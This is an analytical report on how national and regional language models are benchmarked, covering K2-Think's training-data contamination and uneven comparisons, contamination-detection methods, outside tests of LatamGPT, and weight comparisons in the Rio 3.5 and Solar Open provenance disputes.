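Osváth, Héja and Ligeti-Nagy, three of the four researchers who ran the re-evaluation, also co-wrote the PULI paper, though the re-evaluation refers to that paper's authors only in the third person. Their institute created HuLU and HuGME, and Ligeti-Nagy and two of PULI's other developers worked on OpenHuEval with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The Hungarian model with the most favourable result in the re-evaluation was one of the institute's own.

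However, the reviewers also reported that PULI's training data was contaminated with HuLU examples, and showed that ChatPULI scored lower than its base model on most of the translated tests. Other researchers translated those five tests, so neither Racka's 15.76-point deficit nor PULI Trio-Q Chat's 4.7-point lead over its base model depends on a benchmark that the institute wrote. The results from OpenHuEval and HuGME need more caution.

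No reply from the Racka or OTP developers had appeared by early December 2026. Racka's weights are public, so anyone could repeat the tests with the longer limit and the repetition penalties from the model card.

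## United Arab Emirates: searching K2-Think's training data for test questions

K2-Think is a reasoning model from Abu Dhabi. Its developers named the two datasets they had trained it on, both public, so outsiders could search them for test questions. Outsiders could not check this for PULI, because its developers disclosed that they had trained on examples from a Hungarian benchmark but not which ones. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab searched K2-Think's two datasets for the problems in its developers' tests and found many of them.

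The disputed tests were in mathematics and programming, and none was in Arabic or about the Emirates. The case still matters for regional models because outsiders can rarely search a national model's training data.

### What the developers claimed

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 launched K2-Think on 9 September 2025. The university announced that the model had 32 billion parameters and outperformed "flagship reasoning models that are 20X larger" (MBZUAI, 2025).

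Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) report that they built K2-Think by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B in two stages. The model first learned to imitate worked solutions from the AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled dataset. It then attempted nearly 92,000 problems from the Guru dataset, and training reinforced the answers that a program confirmed as correct.

The claim to beat larger models is based on four mathematics tests. Three are competitions with 30 questions each: the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school contest, and the February 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament, HMMT. The fourth, Omni-MATH-HARD, has 173 olympiad problems. The table gives the scores that Cheng and colleagues published, as percentages averaged over 16 runs. The second row shows their scores for the trained model without its outside help. The last column and the weighted average in the second row are calculated from their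 figures.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Omni-MATH-HARD | Average weighted by questions | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Think, full system | 90.8 | 81.2 | 73.8 | 60.7 | 68.0 | 76.6 |
| K2-Think, model alone | 86.3 | 77.7 | 66.5 | 56.7 | 63.6 | 71.8 |
| Nemotron 32B (Nvidia) | 87.1 | 82.7 | 67.3 | 58.9 | 65.8 | 74.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 89.6 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 57.8 | 67.2 | 78.5 |
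| DeepSeek V3.1 (671B) | 91.9 | 82.5 | 83.5 | 53.2 | 64.4 | 77.8 |

The SRI Lab published its objections in a blog post, *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think* (2025).

### Test problems in the training data

Both training datasets contained material from DeepScaleR, an older collection of mathematics problems that includes some from Omni-MATH. Using approximate string matching, which finds nearly identical texts, the SRI Lab found at least 87 of the 173 Omni-MATH-HARD problems in K2-Think's training data. The lab added that several of K2-Think's developers had also built Guru and should have known what was in it.

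The 87 problems found in the training data are half of the test's 173, but the count alone doesn't show how much the score was inflated, because K2-Think might have solved many of them anyway. Its score of 60.7% is about 105 problems. If it solved all 87 that it had seen, it solved only 18 of the other 86, or 21%. If the leak made no difference, 60.7% is a fair score. Anyone with the model could narrow this range by scoring the two halves separately and using a rival's scores to check whether one half is easier. With so few problems in each half, only a gap of about 15 points or more would stand out from chance.

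K2-Think's claimed lead over GPT-OSS 120B is much more fragile than its score. The lead is 0.8 points, or about two questions in 263. K2-Think was five questions ahead on Omni-MATH-HARD and three behind on the other tests combined. If the leak helped it solve just three of the 87 problems, it would have had no lead without that help.

In programming, the SRI Lab found about 22% of the LiveCodeBench problems in the first training dataset. The dataset's creators had filtered out problems published after October 2024, but K2-Think's developers tested it on problems from July 2024 onwards, so problems from July to October could appear in both. By the same arithmetic as before, the model's score of 64.0% could mean it solved as few as 54% of the problems it had not seen.

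Even with the leak, K2-Think scored nine points below the smaller GPT-OSS 20B on LiveCodeBench. Cheng and colleagues list GPT-OSS 20B at 73.22 in their table, but they write that it scored 42.20 and that K2-Think significantly outperformed it. The 42.20 is the score of the Qwen model on the next line of the table, so this looks like a copying error.

OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models may also have been trained on Omni-MATH questions, but neither company publishes its training data, so outsiders can't run the same search. Outsiders found the questions in K2-Think's training data partly because its developers were more open than most.

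### Help from another model

The scores that favour K2-Think come from a system with several parts. An outside language model reads the problem and writes a plan that does not give the answer. K2-Think then writes three solutions, and an outside model compares them in pairs and keeps the one it judges best. The rival models were given no plan and had one attempt at each problem.

Three attempts can help a great deal. If a model solves a problem with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three is correct is

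1 − (1 − p)³

If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, at least one of three independent attempts will be correct 87.5% of the time, though the system gains the full amount only if the judge always picks a correct solution. The real gains were much smaller, probably because a model that fails an olympiad problem once tends to fail it again. On Omni-MATH-HARD, choosing the best of three attempts raised the score from 56.7% to 59.5%, and adding the plan raised it to 60.7%. Across all four tests, the two together added 4.4 points to the weighted average.

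Without those 4.4 points, K2-Think's average falls to 63.6, below the averages of GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek V3.1 and Nemotron 32B. The comparison with Nemotron 32B is the most informative, because Nvidia also built that model from Qwen2.5-32B and released it two months earlier. Nemotron 32B beat the K2-Think model on all four tests.

Cheng and colleagues were open about the design. They call K2-Think a "reasoning system", and they published the scores it gets without outside help, which made this criticism possible. Testing a whole system is legitimate, since its users benefit from every part. But the headline compared it with other models by size and counted only K2-Think's 32 billion parameters. The paper does not name the outside models or give their size. A fair comparison would have either given the other models the same planner, judge and three attempts, or removed these from K2-Think.

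### Weaker versions of the rivals

The comparison was not fair, even though all the models had the same temperature and 64,000-token limit. GPT-OSS also has a setting for reasoning effort. According to the SRI Lab, K2-Think's developers set it to medium, although high is recommended for tests like these.

The lab also objected that the Qwen3 models in the comparison were not the July 2025 versions, although the developers had included GPT-OSS, which came out in August. Cheng and colleagues give Qwen3-30B 58.1% on AIME 2025 and 23.5% on HMMT, while Qwen reported 85.0% and 71.4% for the July version. These scores come from different evaluators, so different settings could explain part of the gap. At face value, the July model, which has slightly fewer parameters than K2-Think, scores higher than the full K2-Think system on AIME 2025 and about 2 points lower on HMMT.

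The developers said in a note that they had used the original version of DeepSeek's R1 and left out its May update, which they considered similar to V3.1. With that note, readers could at least take the choice of version into account.

### An average dominated by one test

Cheng and colleagues calculated their average by dividing total correct answers by total questions. Omni-MATH-HARD has 173 of the 263 questions, so it accounts for 66% of the average's weight. It was also the test that had leaked, and the one on which K2-Think compared best with the larger open models.

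Weighting the four tests equally puts GPT-OSS 120B first with 78.5, followed by DeepSeek V3.1 with 77.8 and K2-Think with 76.6. DeepSeek V3.1, which is about 20 times larger than K2-Think, scored higher than K2-Think on all three competitions. K2-Think's lead over it under unequal weights came entirely from Omni-MATH-HARD.

Weighting tests by their number of questions is defensible, because a 30-question competition gives a very uncertain score and there is a good case for letting a longer test count for more. Equal weights would have been just as arbitrary, and under either average, the gap between K2-Think and GPT-OSS 120B is within the uncertainty from so few questions. But a ranking that reverses under another reasonable average can't support a claim that one model beat another. The developers' choice of weights also magnified the effect of the leak.

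Omni-MATH has other weaknesses. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) have since published a hand-revised version in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, citing the damage that faulty datasets and marking do to benchmarks.

### The rerun

The SRI Lab also ran K2-Think on MathArena, the lab's collection of recent mathematics competitions, using the settings the developers recommend. The lab called K2-Think a competent model that falls well short of its developers' claims. K2-Think scored below GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller model that had trailed it by 15 points in the developers' weighted average.

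The rerun changed several things at once, including the questions and the rivals' settings, so it doesn't show how much of the original advantage came from the leak. It does show that the original ranking did not hold under fairer conditions. The lab behind the rebuttal also runs MathArena, the source of the replacement test, so the two are not independent. However, the lab did not write the questions, which come from public competitions.

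### How the university tested its later models

MBZUAI does not appear to have answered the SRI Lab directly. Its *K2 Think V2* (2026), which announced the next version in January, comes closest to a reply. The new model has 70 billion parameters and is built on the university's own K2-V2 instead of Qwen. The developers describe it as their first "fully sovereign" reasoning model. They list removing benchmark questions among their improvements to Guru, and say that they "fully decontaminated" the new training data. Omni-MATH is not among the tests on the model card.

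They also had the evaluation company Artificial Analysis test the model. The company found that the further reasoning training had raised K2-V2's overall score by 4 points and reduced its hallucination rate from 89% to 52%.

The model card in MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* gives 90.4% on AIME 2025 and 84.8% on HMMT, and labels the scores "pass@1", meaning one answer per question, averaged over 16 runs. The label needs careful reading because the 2025 paper also used it for scores in which an outside model had chosen among three solutions.

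In September 2026, the university released K2 Horizon, six models of up to 375 billion parameters. The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), states that the developers used Artificial Analysis's set-up for every model on nine of the tests in the main comparison. They ran several rivals at maximum reasoning effort. They also published a table in which the largest K2 model leads the other open-weight models on only two tests, and they gave no combined average. These choices address the kind of criticism that K2-Think received, though that may not be why the developers made them.

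Outside scores also need careful reading. On release day, 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reported that the model had scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, 30 points above its predecessor. Artificial Analysis's current page for the model, *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, gives 31. The company has most likely changed the index since then, which would make the two scores incomparable.

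### Searching open training data

The K2 Horizon developers searched their own training data, and their report explains how such a search works.

1. They split each test item into its question, its answer and any accompanying passage.
2. They indexed every run of eight consecutive tokens in those items.
3. They looked for the same runs in each training document. Where one matched, they extended the match token by token to find its full length.
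4. They scored the overlap, counting rare phrases more than common ones and demanding a closer match for short items.
5. They deleted every document that scored 0.85 or more.

The main search found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents. MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, accounted for 85% of the matches. Even in the worst dataset, only 0.026% of documents were contaminated, but a test of a few hundred questions can leak completely through a few hundred documents out of billions.

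A clean result from such a search rules out only near-exact copies in the data that was searched. The developers state that their method will not find paraphrased or translated questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, call such duplicates "soft contamination". This is the most likely kind of leak for Arabic tests translated from English. K2 Horizon's training data includes question-and-answer pairs that other developers had translated from English into Arabic and eight other languages.

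The search may also miss the tests that matter most. The developers scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches for only 18, mostly older ones such as MMLU and GSM8K. GPQA Diamond is the only test in the largest model's main results table that is on the removal list, and the scan found no matches for it.

Outsiders could not repeat the search until the developers released the training data. When the models came out, Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *K2 Horizon* that the promised data was still missing, and IFM wrote in the model card, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, that it would follow. By November the developers had released 21.6 terabytes, but they do not redistribute the multilingual text, which includes the Arabic corpus they built for an earlier family of models. Outsiders can therefore search the English mathematics that K2 Horizon was trained on, but would have to reassemble much of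 the Arabic themselves.

The search of K2-Think's training data was similarly incomplete. Alibaba has not published the training data for Qwen2.5, K2-Think's base model, so the SRI Lab could search only the data the Abu Dhabi team had added, and its count of 87 test questions is a minimum.

### Testing for leaks when the data is closed

For most models, outsiders have to look for traces of a leak in the model's behaviour. The oldest approach uses likelihood. A model tends to find a text that it has seen less surprising than a new one, and the usual measure of surprise is the loss, the average over the text's T tokens:

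loss = −(1/T) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

A low loss is weak evidence that a model was trained on a text, because simple or formulaic text also has a low loss. Two refinements are meant to correct for this. Min-K% uses only the least likely tokens, on the assumption that unfamiliar text usually contains a few very unlikely ones and memorised text does not. The Zlib ratio compares the loss with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, so that repetitive passages aren't mistaken for memorised ones.

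A second approach, the paraphrase check that Uppadhyay and colleagues used on multilingual tests, needs only the model's answers.

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, propose a third approach, called CoDeC. It relies on the fact that a few examples from an unfamiliar test usually help a model to predict the next item, because they show it the style and format. If the model has already absorbed the test, the examples teach it nothing and tend to disrupt what it has memorised. For each item x, the evaluator measures the model's average log-probability twice, first on x alone and then with another item from the same test placed before it:

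Δ(x) = log P(x | another item) − log P(x)

For example, if the figure falls from −1.2 to −1.4, Δ is −0.2 and the item counts as suspicious. The contamination score is the percentage of items with a negative Δ.

Zawalski and colleagues tried this on 13 models with public training data, so they knew which datasets each model had been trained on. They measured how often each method gave a higher score to a dataset the model had been trained on than to one it had not. Guessing would achieve 50%. Loss achieved 75.7%, Min-K% 78.5%, the Zlib ratio 89.6% and CoDeC 99.9%. About 100 items were enough for a stable score, which makes the method practical for small regional tests.

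A high CoDeC score does not prove that the test was in the training data. When Zawalski and colleagues trained a model on part of MMLU, it also looked contaminated on MMLU questions that were not in its training data. Applied to PULI, the method would probably detect the training on HuLU examples, but it could not show whether they came from the part of HuLU meant for training. There is also no universal threshold, because unseen datasets can score anywhere from near 0 to about 60%. The evaluator therefore has to compare several models on the same test and look for an outlier.

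Both CoDeC and the likelihood tests need the probability of each token, which many commercial services don't provide. An outsider who can see only a model's answers, as in one check of South Korean models, can't use either method.

K2-Think is a reasoning model. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, reports that most detection methods are unreliable on such models and in some conditions do little better than guessing. If K2-Think's developers had kept the training data private, an outsider might well have tested the model for contamination, found none and concluded that its Omni-MATH score was clean.

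## Latin America: two open-weight models examined by outsiders

The SRI Lab could check K2-Think because its training data was public. For two Latin American models, outsiders had only the weights, which allow other checks. Anyone with enough computing power can run a model on new tests, and anyone can compare its weights with those of other models to trace its origin. One researcher ran his own tests on LatamGPT, a model for Latin America and the Caribbean. In June 2026, a Chinese laboratory compared weights and found that a model from the city of Rio de Janeiro was a blend of the laboratory's own model and one from Alibaba.

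### A release without scores

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) leads LatamGPT, a project involving 15 countries. Spanish and Portuguese text makes up only 2 to 3% of the training material in existing models, according to Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* describes complaints from users in the region about chatbots that default to phrases from Spain or misread local acronyms.

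CENIA continued pretraining Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on about 230 billion words of regional text in Spanish, Portuguese and Indigenous languages, then tuned the model to follow instructions. The weights came out on 1 June 2026 without benchmark scores. Vladimir Araujo, who had published research on how models forget old skills as they learn new ones, decided not to wait for the official results.

Araujo's *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)* compares LatamGPT with three other instruction-tuned models. One, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, shares LatamGPT's base model. The other two, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, are less than half LatamGPT's size but about two years newer than its base.

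He used two tests of regional culture, both from the LatamGPT project. CHOCLO has 104,847 machine-generated questions on subjects such as food, wildlife, geography and public figures. The trial version of Trueque has 500 human-reviewed questions. A model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, decided whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer.

Araujo found no widely agreed set of tests for general ability in Spanish, so he put together his own from MMLU-ProX (exam questions), MGSM (school mathematics), EQ-Bench (reasoning about emotions) and HeadQA (medical exams). *La Leaderboard* (2025), an earlier community ranking for the languages of Spain and Latin America, was meant to provide such a standard with 66 datasets.

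The table gives his scores. The last column, calculated from them, shows LatamGPT's lead over Llama, with a 95% margin of error that treats the two models' results as separate samples.

| Test, in Spanish | Questions | LatamGPT | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | LatamGPT's lead over Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO | 104,847 | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 | +1.9 (±0.4) |
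| Trueque | 500 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 | +2.6 (±6.2) |
| MMLU-ProX | 11,759 | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 | −15.7 (±1.3) |
| MGSM | 250 | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 | −10.0 (±6.4) |
| EQ-Bench | 168 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 | −6.4 |
| HeadQA | 2,742 | 51.2 | 50.4 | 21.0 | 52.0 | +0.8 (±2.6) |

EQ-Bench has no margin because it awards partial credit, so the formula for right-or-wrong answers doesn't apply.

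### The lead on cultural questions

The margins come from adding the two models' sampling variances:

SE of the difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

On CHOCLO this gives √(0.395 × 0.605/104,847 + 0.376 × 0.624/104,847) = 0.0021, or 0.21 points. LatamGPT's lead of 1.9 points is about nine times this sampling error. Questions about the same dish or the same town aren't fully independent, so the true error is probably larger. But even if CHOCLO contained only about 5,000 independent questions, each repeated 21 times, the lead would still be about twice the sampling error.

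On Trueque, LatamGPT answered 13 more questions correctly than Llama, a lead of 2.6 points. The standard error is 3.2 points, so the true difference could be anything from about 4 points in Llama's favour to 9 points in LatamGPT's.

Comparing the models question by question would narrow this range, but the lead would be significant only if they disagreed on fewer than about 45 of the 500 questions, which is unlikely for two models with such different training. If the true lead is 2.6 points and the models disagree on a fifth of the questions, a test would need about 2,300 questions to detect the lead reliably.

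CHOCLO's size settles whether LatamGPT would still lead on more questions of the same kind, but not whether that kind of question favours LatamGPT. If a program had written a tenth of CHOCLO's questions from documents that were also in LatamGPT's training text, and LatamGPT had scored 19 points higher than Llama on those questions and the same on the rest, its overall lead would be exactly 1.9 points. A million more questions from the same program would reproduce that advantage instead of averaging it out.

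Such an advantage isn't cheating, since CENIA collected regional text to teach its model regional facts. But scoring higher on facts from CENIA's own documents would not show that LatamGPT knows more about Latin America in general. Trueque might have shown that, because its questions are broader and people reviewed them, but it is too short and also comes from the developers' own project.

The training may also have targeted questions like CHOCLO's. In the model card, CENIA lists better "performance on regional tasks" among the aims of the instruction tuning. If those tasks resembled CHOCLO, LatamGPT was trained for this kind of test and Llama was not. Because both models' weights are public, outsiders could look for signs of this with CoDeC, Zawalski and colleagues' contamination check. A much higher contamination score for LatamGPT than for Llama would suggest that LatamGPT was trained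 on CHOCLO or very similar data.

The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, could also have produced a gap this small. LatamGPT and Llama each get about 60% of CHOCLO wrong. If the judge accepted three more of every hundred wrong answers from LatamGPT than from Llama, perhaps because of how LatamGPT words its answers, that would explain nearly the whole lead. Araujo used one judge with the same instructions for every model, which rules out different marking rules but not this kind of bias. He also left out two other parts of CHOCLO's scoring method, which compare wording and meaning automatically, so he treats his scores as consistent with one another but not official.

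### How much the regional text added

LatamGPT outscores Gemma by 8.2 points and Qwen by 12.4 on CHOCLO. Araujo says this is because the newer models' training data never included facts about Chilean dishes or Peruvian traditions, which LatamGPT learned from the regional text.

Judging by his own figures, this probably explains only a small part of the gap. Llama 3.1, which had none of CENIA's training, beats Gemma by 6.3 points and Qwen by 10.5. About three-quarters of LatamGPT's lead over Gemma, and more of its lead over Qwen, probably comes from Meta's model. Size is a likely reason, since a model with 70 billion parameters can store more obscure facts than one with 31 billion. LatamGPT's 1.9-point lead over Llama is the best estimate of what CENIA's own work added, though it includes any difference between CENIA's instruction tuning and Meta's.

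The gain was largest on questions CHOCLO classes as easy, at 2.7 points, and fell to 1.3 points on hard ones. This doesn't fit well with the idea that regional text matters most for obscure facts.

Gemma also trails LatamGPT on CHOCLO but beats it by 12.8 points on Trueque, a gap too large to be due to chance. Both test Latin American culture, but they evidently measure different things. Someone choosing a model for a museum guide or a school would pick LatamGPT based on CHOCLO and Gemma based on Trueque.

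### The gap in general ability

LatamGPT scored 15.7 points below Llama on MMLU-ProX, a gap eight times as large as its lead over Llama on CHOCLO. Araujo suspects that LatamGPT lost general ability after continued pretraining, as the Hungarian models did.

Araujo was more certain in an earlier version of the post, *Local Knowledge at a Price*, where he wrote that continued pretraining had "paid for" the cultural gain with losses almost everywhere else. He also described the Llama model in his table as LatamGPT's base model. In the later version, he corrected this to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had tuned to answer questions. Part of the gap could therefore come from Meta being better at that tuning than CENIA.

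Araujo still thinks continued pretraining is the likelier cause. Meta's tuning raised Llama's own score on the English test MMLU from 79.3 to 83.6, so he would expect tuning to raise LatamGPT's score, not lower it by 16 points. This holds only if CENIA's tuning worked about as well as Meta's. MMLU-ProX also credits only answers in the expected form, so a badly tuned model can lose points for form alone. Araujo notes that the version of LatamGPT from before the tuning would help identify the cause, but CENIA has not released it.

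HeadQA is the only general test on which LatamGPT kept up, and its results are the least trustworthy. Gemma scored 21% in each of three runs, which is worse than guessing. Araujo set that score aside as an artefact of the test software because Gemma leads on every other general test. That explanation seems right, but the same fault might have distorted the other models' scores too.

Every other result in the table comes from a single run. Gemma and Qwen ran with their reasoning modes off, which probably lowered their scores on mathematics and exam questions, but both still beat LatamGPT on these. All the tests were in Spanish, so they don't measure how well LatamGPT handles Portuguese, the language of Brazil, the region's most populous country.

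In late July 2026, LatamGPT's model card still listed a data catalogue and a technical report as coming "soon". CENIA appears to have published no benchmark scores by early December. Outsiders therefore had no official score to dispute, but people choosing a model had to rely on one researcher's blog.

### Rio de Janeiro's model

Rio's municipal technology company, IplanRio, did publish benchmark scores. In April 2026 the city had announced Rio 3 Open, a family of six open models, which it presented as proof that Rio could develop its own AI "without depending on foreign platforms". *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), an analysis by the software developer AkitaOnRails, quotes that announcement and compares successive descriptions of Rio 3.5 Open 397B, a model from the next generation.

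The new model attracted wide attention in mid-June. Its original description, IplanRio's *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, survives in a copy that another user uploaded. It calls the model a "frontier-class general-purpose AI model". IplanRio wrote that it had "post-trained" the model from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, meaning it had trained Alibaba's finished model further to improve its answers. It also published a table comparing the two models, in which Rio scored 88.0 to Qwen's 87.8 on MMLU-Pro, but 81.6 to Qwen's 84.7 on a test of understanding video.

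On 14 June, the Shanghai laboratory Nex-AGI objected. On its page at the code-sharing site GitHub, the user 00INDEX stated that the Rio model was a direct blend of Qwen and Nex-AGI's own model, Nex-N2-Pro. IplanRio had credited Qwen but not Nex. Nex-AGI's *Nex-N2-Pro* explains that the laboratory had made its model by training the same Qwen model further.

Nex-AGI's first evidence was the model's behaviour. IplanRio's service gave the model a hidden instruction that it was Rio. Nex-AGI removed the instruction and asked the model 120 questions about its identity. The model identified itself as Nex in 95 answers and as Rio in none. It also repeated a description of Nex-AGI that the laboratory had written for its own model. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's name.

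### How comparing weights works

The stronger evidence came from the weights. Merging is a common way to combine models with the same design, and in its simplest form it takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding numbers. If R, N and Q stand for the weights of Rio, Nex and Qwen, a merge means

R = αN + (1 − α)Q

where α is Nex's share. Subtracting Q from both sides gives

R − Q = α(N − Q)

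So if Rio is a merge, each of its weights should differ from Qwen's in the same direction as Nex's does, and the size of the difference should be the same fraction of Nex's for every weight. For example, if three of Qwen's weights are 1.00, 2.00 and −1.00, and Nex's are 1.10, 1.90 and −0.80, a merge with 60% Nex has weights of 1.06, 1.94 and −0.88. Nex's weights differ from Qwen's by 0.10, −0.10 and 0.20, and the merge's differ by 0.06, −0.06 and 0.12, which is 60% of each.

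Real models have billions of weights, so the test summarises how well the two sets of changes line up. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos = (R − Q)·(N − Q) / (‖R − Q‖ ‖N − Q‖)

The dot means multiplying the changes pair by pair and adding the results, and the double bars give the overall size of each set of changes. A cosine of 1 means the two sets of changes are perfectly proportional. Unrelated sets give a value near 0.

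AkitaOnRails lists the figures Nex-AGI reported for four parts of the network. The last column, 1 − cos², is the share of Rio's squared change from Qwen that a merge with Nex does not explain.

| Part of the model | Nex's share (α) | Cosine | Unexplained by a merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (sections used selectively for each token) | 0.571 | 0.993 | 1.4% |
| Output layer | 0.574 | 0.991 | 1.8% |
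| Attention | 0.585 | 0.986 | 2.8% |
| Linear attention | 0.586 | 0.984 | 3.2% |

The experts make up 387 billion of the model's 397 billion parameters, according to The Context's *Rio's sovereign LLM falls apart*. The article estimates that two unrelated sets of changes of this size would have a cosine of about ±0.0001, so a cosine of 0.99 is thousands of standard deviations from chance.

This comparison with chance slightly overstates the case. Two laboratories that trained Qwen on similar material might push its weights in similar directions without copying from each other, so the fair comparison is with other models trained from Qwen. Nex-AGI also made that comparison and reported in the post, which *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (2026) reproduces, that the same formula does not explain other models adapted from Qwen. A cosine near 0.99 with almost the same α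 in all 60 layers is very hard to explain except by a merge.

An exact merge would give a cosine of 1, apart from rounding. Rounding may well explain the remaining 1 to 3%, because the models store each weight with only a few digits and the differences between them are tiny. A little further training after the merge could also explain it, and the cosines alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

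Comparing weights takes much less computing power than running the model. Rio was too large for AkitaOnRails to run on his computer, so he did not test it. The comparison handles one block of weights at a time, so it needs a lot of disk space but no specialised chips.

Comparing weights can detect only some kinds of borrowing, though. The investigator has to guess the source models and have their weights. Someone can also defeat a simple number-by-number comparison by reordering a network's internal units, which doesn't change its answers. And if a developer trains its model on another model's answers (distillation), the two models' weights need not be similar.

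### The city's explanation

IplanRio conceded the main point and rewrote the model card to describe a merge of Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen, followed by distillation from a stronger model. It said it had uploaded the merged version by mistake instead of the final distilled one, and it apologised "profusely".

The company gave a fuller account to the Brazilian technology site TecMundo. In *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA*, Gonçalves (2026) quotes its statement that merging suited the city because it kept computing costs low, and that further training had always been planned. IplanRio attributed the missing credit to human error.

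Uploading the wrong file is a plausible mistake, and it would explain why Nex-AGI found no sign of training. It doesn't explain why the model card left out Nex, because by IplanRio's account the final model would also have contained Nex-N2-Pro. The omission was a separate error, which IplanRio corrected only after Nex-AGI published its evidence.

The Context goes further and treats the 40% of Qwen as a sign of intent to deceive. It argues that Nex alone would have been stronger, so the only reason to add Qwen was to disguise the source. This argument is weak, because developers often merge a specialised model with its base to recover abilities that the specialised training damaged. It is doubtful that merging helped here, and Nex-AGI said in TecMundo that it could have made the model worse, but a bad engineering decision is not evidence of deceit.

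Either account raises a problem for the published scores. If IplanRio measured them on the merged model, much of any gain over Qwen probably came from Nex-AGI's work. AkitaOnRails' own programming test is consistent with this, since Qwen scored 42 out of 100 and Nex-N2-Pro scored 83, though the test was a single task and he did not run Rio on it. If IplanRio measured the scores on the distilled model, outsiders could not download the model that was tested. A comparison with Nex-N2-Pro would have shown whether the city had improved on the main model it built from, but the original card never mentioned Nex.

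The distilled model would resolve this, but IplanRio does not appear to have released it. Copies of the merged version still circulate. tarruda offers a compressed copy, *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*, crediting both source models and noting that he has not verified the merge himself. AkitaOnRails had not repeated the calculation either. IplanRio confirmed which models were merged, but the exact proportions still rest on Nex-AGI's figures.

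Using the two models was not wrong in itself, because both Qwen and Nex-N2-Pro have the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and republish them if they keep the notices of authorship. The more serious problem was the mayor's public claim that Rio 3.5 was "trained in Rio with public funding over the last year". A member of the team replied that it had used no public money, and there was no evidence that the downloadable file had received any training in Rio.

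### Solar Open: similar weights without copying

A dispute in South Korea five months earlier shows how a comparison of weights can mislead. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of Sionic AI, accused the Korean company Upstage of adapting a Chinese model, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air, and presenting it as its own Solar Open 100B. Upstage had entered the model in a state-funded competition to build national models from scratch.

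Ko's main evidence was that one set of parameters, called LayerNorm, had a cosine similarity of 96.8% in the two models, according to KoreaTechDesk. This measures something different from Nex-AGI's 0.984 to 0.993, because Ko compared the raw values, whereas Nex-AGI first subtracted the weights of a known common ancestor and compared what was left.

Raw LayerNorm values tend to be similar in any two models. These parameters rescale the signals inside a network, usually start at 1, and mostly stay positive during training. Two long lists of positive numbers point in roughly the same direction even if nothing connects them. If the numbers in each list vary independently around their average, and s is their standard deviation divided by that average, the expected cosine is

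cos ≈ 1/(1 + s²)

With a typical variation of 18% around the average, this gives 1/(1 + 0.18²) = 0.969, so two unrelated models could easily produce Ko's figure. Subtracting the average from each list before comparing them would remove the effect. LayerNorm parameters are also a tiny fraction of a model's weights, whereas Nex-AGI's test covered every part of the network.

Upstage made a similar point in its defence. At a meeting in Seoul on 2 January, its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, insisted that his team had built the model from scratch, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. Upstage invited outside experts and broadcast the session on YouTube. VentureSquare's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* reports the company's argument that the statistics of some layers converge in large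 models because of how such networks are built.

Ko soon apologised publicly and accepted that similar layer values were not enough to show that the models shared weights. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that the science minister thanked both men for how they resolved the dispute.

Ko's withdrawal shows that his evidence was too weak, but it does not prove that Upstage trained every weight itself. Comparing the much larger attention and expert weights would be more informative, as would records from the training run. Critics had also pointed to borrowed code. Digital Today reported that Kim acknowledged that Upstage had used parts of an openly licensed code library so that more people could run the model, and that it had since corrected the wording of the credit. That code runs the finished model, so it is not evidence of where the weights came from.

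## Southeast Asia: developers that write the test and run the leaderboard

Several of Southeast Asia's main developers evaluate their models on tests they wrote or maintain, and some also run the leaderboards. OTP's developers in Hungary also wrote some of their own tests, and LatamGPT's clearest lead came on CHOCLO, a test from its own project. AI Singapore, a state-funded programme based at the National University of Singapore, builds the SEA-LION models, maintains a set of tests called SEA-HELM, and runs the leaderboard that ranks models on it. In Malaysia, YTL AI Labs co-wrote the MalayMMLU benchmark and then announced that its own model, ILMU, had the highest score. The Alibaba team behind SeaLLMs, a family of regional models, has two tests and a leaderboard of its own.

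### How AI Singapore built SEA-HELM

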